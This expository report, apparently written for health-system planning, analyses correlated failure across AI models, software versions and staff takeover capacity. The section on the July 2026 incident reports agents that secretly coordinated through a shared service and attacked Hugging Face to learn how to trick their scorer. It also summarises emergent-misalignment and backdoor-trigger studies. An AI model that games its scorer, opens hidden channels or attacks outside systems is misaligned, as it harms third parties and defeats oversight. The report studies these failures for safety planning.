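Training a model for one task can change how it does others, because the training alters weights that all the tasks use. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model about matters unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, its answers were hostile to people or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

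When the requests in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model stayed normal on other topics, so insecure code alone did not produce the effect. Another model was trained on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. It gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so ordinary tests would have missed the change.

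Later work found the effect with other kinds of training data and in other models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were then harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), largely restored an affected model's normal behaviour by training it on a few hundred examples of good answers.

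Further training for one task could therefore damage the hospital model's performance on another. If the hospital fine-tuned its model on old prescription records that contained many unsafe doses, the model's triage might also get worse, and a test of prescription checks alone would not show it. The hospital can't use the 20% and 40% rates to estimate how likely this is, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data and asked questions designed to reveal the effect. The experiments show that one cause can worsen performance on tasks with no obvious connection, but they did not measure how often two critical tasks fail together. The damage also resembles the milder kind of shared cause in Vasicek's model more than a total failure.

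### Withdrawal of the model

A hospital can lose access to a model that works perfectly if the developer retires it, a government restricts it, or a contract ends. The suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 is a recent example. Losing the model stops every task that runs on it, along with any backup that uses another copy. Because the outage is visible, staff can start taking over at once.

Even with staff working at their full takeover capacity, 23,000 decisions a day go unmade, or 322,000 in total if the hospital needs two weeks to install and test a replacement. Takeover capacity measured over one day may also fall during the second week, as people tire and other work piles up. An announced retirement date gives the hospital time to test a replacement first, so the amount of notice matters as much as the number of staff.

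### How 700 agents joined one attack

In July 2026, many copies of one model took part in the same harmful act while exchanging messages, which makes the case useful for separating failures that share a cause from failures that spread between copies. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills and intended each to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied software to the agents. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

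The agents' main aim was to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The agents shared several possible causes of failure. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran the same internal OpenAI model. All or nearly all had tasks from the same test, whose authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task had an incentive to look for another way to get a passing score, and it could look for one in the shared software service.

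Two events suggest that these shared causes mattered even without messages between agents. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software service, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there, but by 8 July newly launched agents were using the service to communicate again. About five hours after the first new board became active, another agent set up what became the main board, with no information about the first. The most likely explanation for both boards is something the agents shared, such as the model, its training or the test.

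The attack spread largely by propagation. Early on 11 July, only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, another confirmed and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board in this period, more than 90% joined. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, so using a second model does not stop propagation if its copies read the same messages.

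METR's evidence doesn't show precisely how much the agents' messages to each other contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Its records cover only agents that used the board, so they don't show how many would have attacked in isolation. The 20% that took part early on can't stand in for isolated agents, because they were already exchanging messages. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the board but fewer than one in ten of all those OpenAI had launched.

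Blocking the messages would probably have prevented the jump from 20% to 90%, but agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to cheat. Removing those tasks would have addressed that reason but left the channel open. Nobody had designed it as a channel, and a hospital that lists only the intended connections between its AI tools could likewise overlook one. If all four tools read and write free-text notes in the patient record, a note from one could act as an instruction to the others.

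At about 1.30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including the eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. The stop resembled an outage with a shared cause, and here it reduced the harm. OpenAI later shut down the internal model and restricted access to it so tightly that neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could test it.

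The investigation was itself exposed to a shared cause of failure, because it relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long records, so they used copies of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

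### Simulated traders and misleading news

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that vary the share of work held by one model. The experiment simulated a market in a single asset and raised the share of traders run by a language model from 0 to 100%. The other traders placed random orders. Each AI trader was given the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the asset's true value. In each of 100 rounds, the price rose or fell in proportion to the traders' net purchases. The true value started at 100, jumped to 120 at round 33 and fell to 90 at round 66. Ross and colleagues measured the average gap between the price and the true value.

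The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite separately, with five runs per condition. When the information was sound, increasing the AI share of trading always brought the price closer to the true value. When AI ran all the trading, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. The AI traders all reacted to the same gap between price and value, and their similarity helped because they read that gap correctly.

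Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. They ran each condition three times, with the two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This time the error grew as the AI share rose, and in an all-AI market it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order the models placed with neutral commentary moved the price towards the true value, but with the misleading commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

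The best share therefore depends on how often the shared information is wrong. Suppose AI traders made no error when the information was sound, and six times the random traders' error when it was misleading. An all-AI market would then be worse on average than one with only random traders if the information was misleading more than a sixth of the time. The measured range of five to seven times puts this threshold between 14% and 20%. The true threshold would be lower, because AI traders do make some errors with sound information. It would be lower again if the alternative were competent people instead of random orders. An organisation that cared mainly about its worst days would want an even smaller share.

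The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to real markets, let alone hospitals. The simulation had one asset, simple trading rules and only three to five runs. The misleading commentary was unanimous, never stopped and told the traders to act on the lower value, whereas real news is usually mixed. Ross and colleagues did not test whether the error persists as the number of traders grows, though their theory predicts the same variance floor as for the 100 tasks. They also leave open whether other kinds of work would show the same pattern. The warning about testing does carry over, because a hospital that raised its model's share of the tasks step by step, and saw better results at each step, would learn little about what happens when all the tasks receive the same wrong information.

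### What weakens the link

Ross and colleagues divide the part of a trader's behaviour that the price gap doesn't explain into three components: one from the model family, one from surroundings that all traders share, and one specific to each trader. If their variances are A, E and O respectively, the correlation between two traders from the same family is (A + E)/(A + E + O). For traders from different families it is E/(A + E + O), assuming the families themselves have nothing in common. Ross and colleagues' own comparison of seven models casts doubt on that assumption.

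The same formula can describe errors in two hospital tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 4, E = 2 and O = 4. Two tasks that use the same model and read the same patient records then have a correlation of 0.6. Moving one task to an unrelated model lowers the correlation to 0.2. Keeping the model but giving each task its own data, with unrelated errors, lowers it to 0.4, because each task then has a separate E component. Nobody has measured these components for critical work, so a hospital can't yet tell which change would help more.

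Giving each task its own data source helps most against faults in the data. If triage takes a patient's age from the nurse and the prescription check takes it from the pharmacy, one wrong entry can't affect both. Separate sources don't protect against an update that makes the model misread every age it receives. In the trading experiment, every trader drew on the same pool of commentary, so their errors did not cancel out. Separate sources might have reduced the damage, but Ross and colleagues did not test that.

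Giving each copy its own prompt confines a bad instruction to one copy, and may also make the copies respond differently to the same case. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each task prevents training for one task from affecting the others, though the hospital then has to test each copy. All these copies still share the original model's weaknesses, and the vendor can withdraw them all on the same day.

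Local checks, by contrast, stop errors after the model has made them. Suppose a fault gives a patient both a wrong triage score and a wrong dose. If a nurse checking the score and a pharmacist checking the dose each independently catch nine in ten such errors, both errors reach the patient in one case in a hundred, even though the model's two failures were perfectly correlated. The checks lose this advantage if the fault produces more errors than the nurse and pharmacist have time to examine, or if the nurse and pharmacist rely on the model's summary of the case.

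A shared cause also makes an error in one task a useful warning about the others. Staff quickly notice a roster that leaves a ward without nurses, but may miss a slightly low triage score. If roster errors jump the day after an update, the hospital has reason to check triage before anyone reports a problem there. To link the errors to the update, it needs a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its servers. Anthropic knew in August 2025 that complaints were increasing, but had no clear way to link them to its recent changes.

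## Whether several AI models fail independently

A second copy of a model repeats the first copy's mistakes, so a hospital that wants a useful backup needs a different model. How much that helps depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same patient. Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. With only two versions, the computer can still detect a disagreement. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

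### Programs written by different people

This method works best if separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

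Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases, which they thought equivalent to about twenty years of use. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 7 cases in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

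The overlap was very uneven. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one particular program from California failed with it every time. Many other pairs never failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that voting still helped. A majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 4 cases in 100,000, nearly twenty times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program. The counts also imply that when one program failed, a second one picked at random failed with it about 2% of the time. That is comparable to a beta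 factor of 2%, which is within the range IEC 61508 gives for the computing part of a safety system.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on casual development methods. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. They also cited a NASA experiment that reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they had studied, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

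Two programs can fail together even when their faults differ. Knight and Leveson found that the same inputs triggered faults in quite different parts of two programs. A search for identical bugs would therefore miss some of these shared failures.

### Why hard cases defeat separate programs

Eckhardt and Lee proposed an explanation in 1985, and Hughes published a similar one for hardware in 1987. As Littlewood explains, some inputs are harder than others. For a given input, let θ be the fraction of all the programs people might write for the job that would fail on it. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

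P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability of one program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than p² suggests, even though neither team influenced the other, because a failure of the first program is a sign that the input is hard.

Suppose every program fails half the time on the same 1% of inputs and 0.5% of the time on the other 99%. One program then fails on about 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about one input in 10,000. Instead, they both fail on about one in 400, 25 times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard 1%. Adding a third program only about halves the joint failure rate, because it also has an even chance of failing on a hard input.

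Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own θ, and the probability of joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. If a different 1% of inputs were hard for each of methods A and B in the example, the programs would fail together on about 7.5 inputs in 100,000, compared with 9.9 for independent failures and 252 when the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood thought such negative correlation might be very rare in practice.

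If two programs made by method A are as likely to fail together as two made by method B, then one of each is no more likely to fail together than either pair. Let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that a program made by each method fails on a given input. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, the average of θ_A × θ_B is never more than half the sum of the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². The rule doesn't apply if one method is much worse than the other, and then two programs made by the better method may be the safer choice.

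Nobody could measure θ well for ordinary software, because a project could afford only two or three versions. Researchers can now give the same questions to dozens or hundreds of AI models.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used results for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and for 349 models on about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

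| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Correlated errors matter when a hospital compares two models and asks a pharmacist to check the prescriptions on which they disagree. If both models are wrong about 100 prescriptions and give the same wrong answer for 60, the pharmacist sees only the other 40. Correlated errors also matter when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given too.

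But the random baseline is too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting and two unrelated models might both choose the most plausible one. A mistake in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two models that gave the true answer would be marked as making the same error. The study also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which determines how much protection a backup gives.

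A simulated job market in the same study shows how little using many models can help. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants were probably poorly suited to the job, so the models' shared low rankings of them may have been correct.

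### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate is the fraction of cases on which every model in a group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%.

A majority vote, or a router that sends each question to the model most likely to get it right, always returns an answer that one of the models gave, so it can't correctly answer the 17 questions that every model got wrong. The accuracy of any such method is at most one minus the all-wrong rate, or 94.8% here. The best single model scored 83.6%, so even a perfect router could add only 11.2 percentage points. A system that writes a new answer, or passes the question to a person, isn't bound by this limit.

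The best model got 54 questions wrong, and the other 66 models all got the same 17 of those wrong. Any of them used as a backup would therefore have failed on at least 31% of the best model's errors. In a smaller test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed on the same five, nearly half of the best model's eleven failures. Both figures are far higher than the 2% for a pair of programs in 1986, although Chen used questions chosen for their difficulty, while Knight and Leveson tried to imitate normal use.

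If the 31% applied to the hospital's prescription checks, a second model would repeat at least 93 of the first model's 300 daily errors. If the two models failed independently, each with a 1% error rate, the second would repeat three.

The correlation between pairs of models, the usual measure of their overlap, doesn't determine how often three or more models are all wrong on the same question. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independent models would be. If all three are independent, they are all wrong together on an eighth of the questions. But the same figures also fit a case where either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, so all three are never wrong together. They also fit a case where either one or all three are wrong on each question, and all three are wrong together on a quarter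 of the questions.

Chen found that predictions based on pairs of models underestimated how often all the models were wrong at once. The one-factor model that Vasicek used for loans predicted a rate of 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. The measured rate was about two and a half times the first prediction, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4 times. An earlier version of Chen's analysis showed a gap of 32 times because it used the correlation between observed errors, 0.53, instead of the correlation between hidden scores, 0.78, which the model requires.

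The remaining gap grows with the number of models, from nothing for two to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a fraction π of all questions, and each of m models independently gets a fraction a of the rest wrong, the rate at which all m are wrong is π + (1 − π)aᵐ. Adding models shrinks only the second term, as adding identical channels does in the beta-factor formula.

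This evidence is limited. With only 17 failures, the true all-wrong rate for such questions could be from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few errors in the answer key, or correct answers the automatic grader failed to recognise, would also look like questions that every model gets wrong.

The test format also affects whether joint failures show up. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. Chen then gave models 79 of these questions without the answer options, and all the models failed on the same ten. Multiple choice can hide joint failures because, with four options, 52 models guessing at random would almost never all be wrong. Triage tests, where a model picks one of a few urgency levels, could hide them in the same way. A lucky guess doesn't help a hospital, because nobody knows which model made it. The free-response result also has a weakness,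 since five language models graded the answers and may have made the same mistakes.

### What a vote among models gains

A group of models can gain little from a vote even when it has room for improvement. Chen compared the majority vote of every trio from a group of 15 models with the trio's best member. On average, the vote was 2 percentage points worse on a mixed set of questions and 10 points worse on a harder set, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Routers, which choose a model for each question, did little better. One trained on the text of the questions captured 9% of the possible gain, which could have been chance. Another, itself a language model, sent every question to the best model.

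Voting works better when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three attempts by the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the best model's repeated attempts. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On the mathematics questions, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

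Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked Knight and Leveson's question about AI-written programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. A solution counted as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91.

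Nogueira and colleagues compared this gain with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Votes among three solutions achieved 43% of that gain, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models made much more difference than the programming language or the instructions, so a hospital that gives one model several differently worded prompts shouldn't expect much from a vote among the answers.

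The baseline treats all tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from a few difficult tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than from similarities between the AI models. The cause doesn't matter to someone relying on the vote, but it does affect the remedy, because a new model with a different design would still face the same difficult cases.

### Whether a different supplier helps

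The simplest way to seek diversity among models is to buy them from different companies. Kim et al. and Chen both found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but the effect was often small.

| Study and test | Measure | Increase when both models have the same supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same answer when both are wrong | 6.6 percentage points |
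| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same answer when both are wrong | 2.2 percentage points |
| Kim and colleagues, job applications | Correlation of rating errors | 0.02, could be chance |
| Chen, mixed questions | Correlation of errors | 0.07 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.02 |

On Helm, when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation, agreement on wrong answers rose by 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared supplier. Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models acted more alike in their simulated market. The questions that good models still get wrong are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, which may explain part of the effect on Helm.

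Models from different suppliers can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, went further and called models from three suppliers a single oracle with noise. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as before. This filter can't detect an answer that only one or two of the models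 had seen.

The way Spiro calculated the errors is a more serious problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All the models share the outcome, which by itself makes their errors correlated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any in the study. The high correlations therefore don't show that the models reason alike. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common flaw.

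Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of diversity than the supplier's name. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program, since texts that share many patterns take up much less space compressed together than separately. They then checked whether this measure predicted shared errors on ten other question sets, after allowing for differences in how often each character appeared.

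Models whose texts had less in common made fewer of the same errors on all ten sets. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors. This correlation is too weak to be the basis for buying a particular pair of models, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. But the method needs no answer key, so a hospital could use it to choose which pairs to test properly.

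Similar training data would explain why models from different companies have the same blind spots. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate two reasons why models trained on one dataset may all be wrong about the same person. One is that the data contain enough information but a training run went wrong by chance, in which case another run may do better. The other is that the data contain nothing about people like this one, and only more independent data can help. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a random set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such patient, and any number of models trained on that set could then make the same mistake. Reducing the chance of missing such patients to 1% takes about 46,000 records.

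These findings conflict less than they seem to. Replacing a second copy with a different model reduces shared errors considerably, as the drop in correlation from 0.80 to 0.42 suggests. Choosing one from another supplier reduces them only a little further, but a supplier's server faults, bad updates and withdrawals are also less likely to affect another company's model. None of these studies measured failures of that kind, so they can't show whether it is realistic to assume that a tenth of failures have a shared cause in the ten systems that divided up the health service's tasks.

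### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Models from different suppliers may also have had similar safety training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether proposed AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. Developers often plan to combine several techniques so that one still works if another fails. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

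Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques include training on human ratings of a model's answers, which many developers now do routinely, and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The conditions include a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though they differ in notable ways.

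Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and gives no measured correlations. They also chose to study general conditions, which by definition can affect many kinds of technique, so they were bound to find some overlap. They left out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from an unsafe model, but they consider these promising additions because they work differently. They advise that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but fails together with the others.

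### When a second check makes people careless

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. They add complexity, and people may take less care because they expect someone or something else to catch their mistakes. Sagan wrote about guarding nuclear sites, but early N-version programming is also a good example. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates expected that writing several versions of a program would save money on testing each one, and that someone even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

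The objection is strongest when the second check repeats many of the first one's errors. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists catch nine in ten of the model's 300 daily prescription errors, so 30 reach patients. The hospital adds a second model that repeats 31% of the errors and exposes the rest, leaving 93 for the pharmacists to find. If they still catch nine in ten, only about nine reach patients. But if two matching answers reassure them so much that they catch only six in ten, 37 reach patients, more than before. The second model does harm if the pharmacists catch fewer than about 68% of the remaining errors.

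A hospital can test for this by planting known errors in the pharmacists' work and counting how many they catch before and after it adds the second model. It could also hide the second model's answer until the pharmacist has decided. The added complexity is harder to avoid, since something has to compare the answers, and the comparison can fail too.

### From test questions to daily work

Critics could also object that errors on test questions are weak evidence of how models fail in service. Test questions are often hard on purpose, which probably exaggerates the share of errors that models have in common. Tests also leave out bad updates, shared servers and faulty patient records, which would make joint failures more common in service than in the tests. The published figures could therefore be too high or too low for a hospital.

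The best evidence on commercial products is fairly old. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed more often than expected, and every product failed on some people's data. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom the other systems already served correctly. The products were in real use, but the researchers tested them on prepared datasets.

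A hospital can measure how often two models fail on the same cases in its own work without much effort. If pharmacists review 500 random prescription checks by the first model each day and find about five errors, they will have 100 errors after 20 days. If a second model then gets 30 of those 100 cases wrong, it probably fails on between 21% and 40% of the cases the first model gets wrong. Showing that joint errors are very rare is much harder, because a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 checked cases, the same number as for a single system.

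### A second method that does not use AI

A check that works in a different way may be more useful than a better AI model. Suppose the hospital's two models are each wrong on 1% of prescriptions, and the second repeats 31% of the first model's errors. Both are wrong on 0.31% of prescriptions. The short program that blocks doses above a fixed maximum might miss 20% of the first model's errors. If those misses are unrelated to what makes a case hard for the model, errors get past both the model and the program on only 0.2% of prescriptions. The program gives better protection than the second model, even though it is a much poorer judge of prescriptions in general.

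Littlewood and Miller's formula explains why this can work. An AI model might do badly on unusual combinations of illnesses, while the program does badly on drugs missing from its table. The cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other, which keeps the covariance low. The program would also keep working if the model received a bad update or was withdrawn. However, it might raise many false alarms, each of which takes up a pharmacist's time.

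In a study that Stanford HAI describes, three AI models and two dermatologists judged 656 images of skin conditions. The models' results matched more often than expected on darker skin and slightly less often than expected on lighter skin, but the dermatologists' results showed no such difference. This suggests that a dermatologist might catch some errors that several models share, although two dermatologists are too few to estimate how many.

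Human judgement isn't necessarily independent of AI, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT appeared, tended to err on the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is based on only five topics and could be due to chance. A pharmacist who reads the model's answer first, or works from the same faulty record, is even more likely to repeat the model's mistake.

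A simple program can do only part of the work. A dose table can stop a tenfold overdose, but it can't determine which of two patients with chest pain needs a doctor first. For triage, the only complete alternative to AI may be experienced nurses, and the hospital has a limited number of them.

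## How much work people can take over when the system fails

When an AI system stops, people usually have to do most of its work. How much they can do depends on how fast the work arrives, how much time staff can spare and how long the outage lasts. These factors limit the share of critical work that one system should hold.

### A limit from staff and time

Suppose a hospital has λ critical decisions to make an hour, and one AI system makes a share s of them. If the system stops, sλ decisions an hour go unmade. Staff can spare enough time to make μ of them an hour, so the backlog grows by sλ − μ an hour and reaches (sλ − μ)D after an outage of D hours. If the hospital can tolerate a backlog of B decisions, (sλ − μ)D must not exceed B, which gives

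s ≤ (μ + B/D)/λ

With 500 decisions an hour, spare capacity for 50 and a tolerable backlog of 400, the limit for a two-hour outage is (50 + 200)/500, or 50%. For an eight-hour outage it is (50 + 50)/500, or 20%. If staff have lost practice and can make only 25 decisions an hour, the eight-hour limit falls to 15%.

| Length of outage | Largest share, staff make 50 an hour | Largest share, staff make 25 an hour | Largest share, staff make 50 an hour and nothing waits over an hour |
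|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 8% | 10% |

As an outage gets longer, the tolerable backlog matters less and the limit approaches μ/λ, which is 10% here. The backlog matters more than staff capacity in a short outage. For a two-hour outage, doubling staff capacity raises the limit from 50% to 60%, while doubling the tolerable backlog raises it to 90%. The hospital also has to decide how long an outage to plan for. For example, it could choose a length that it expects outages to exceed only once in ten years, if it has the records to estimate one.

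The last column of the table adds a limit on waiting time, because waits can be long even with a backlog of 400. If staff take decisions in the order they arrive, the longest wait is for the last one they reach before the system returns. That decision arrived μD/(sλ) hours into the outage, so it has waited D × (1 − μ/(sλ)) hours. For an eight-hour outage with the share at its 20% limit, that is four hours. If no decision may wait more than W hours, the share must stay below μ/(λ(1 − W/D)) for any outage longer than W. For triage, where a few minutes may matter, this limit is barely more than μ/λ. Staff can do better by taking urgent cases first, if they can tell which are urgent without the system.

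### Wrong decisions cannot wait in a queue

The formula assumes that a decision does no harm while it waits for staff. This assumption is wrong for silent failures, because nurses have already given the wrong doses by the time anyone notices the fault. It is then too late for spare staff to take over those decisions, so they can only find them and try to repair the damage.

The number of wrong decisions therefore needs its own limit, as it did for the prescription checks. If a fault makes a fraction f of the system's decisions wrong and goes unnoticed for T hours, and the hospital can tolerate H wrong decisions, the system's share must not exceed H/(λfT). With H = 60 and a fault that makes 2% of decisions wrong until staff find it a day later, the limit is 25%. Hiring more staff doesn't change this limit unless they help detect the fault.

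A silent failure also makes the outage that follows it harder to handle. Once staff discover the fault and switch the system off, they have to recheck its past decisions as well as make the new ones. If each recheck takes as long as a new decision, the backlog starts at sλT instead of zero, and the limit becomes

s ≤ (μD + B)/(λ(D + T))

For an eight-hour outage, four hours of undetected errors lower the limit from 20% to 13%, and a full day lowers it to 5%.

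### The flight plan that stopped British air traffic systems

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic controllers stopped working. Its operator, NATS (En Route) plc, known as NERL, had a main system and a backup in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how a single flight plan stopped both within about 20 seconds.

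The airline had correctly filed the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the aircraft would leave British airspace, the software looked for a suitable waypoint, a named position on the route, that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because a European system had added them later. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft would apparently leave British airspace long before entering it, so the software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself. The backup then received the same plan and also disconnected itself.

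NERL had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, failed to include the necessary logic. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination of waypoints. Its designers had made it shut down when it found such an error rather than risk passing wrong data to controllers unnoticed.

The software typically processes 700 to 800 flight plans in a busy hour. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand, using seven terminals that NERL provided for correcting the occasional rejected plan. The automatic systems did nearly all of the work, and staff could take over about 8% of their share.

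Controllers also had a buffer, because their system stores four hours of flight data. But stored data become inaccurate as aircraft change speed, height or route. NERL estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes for staff to enter by hand, however much data the system has stored. A hospital could similarly overestimate how large a backlog it can tolerate if it relied on yesterday's bed plan for a whole day.

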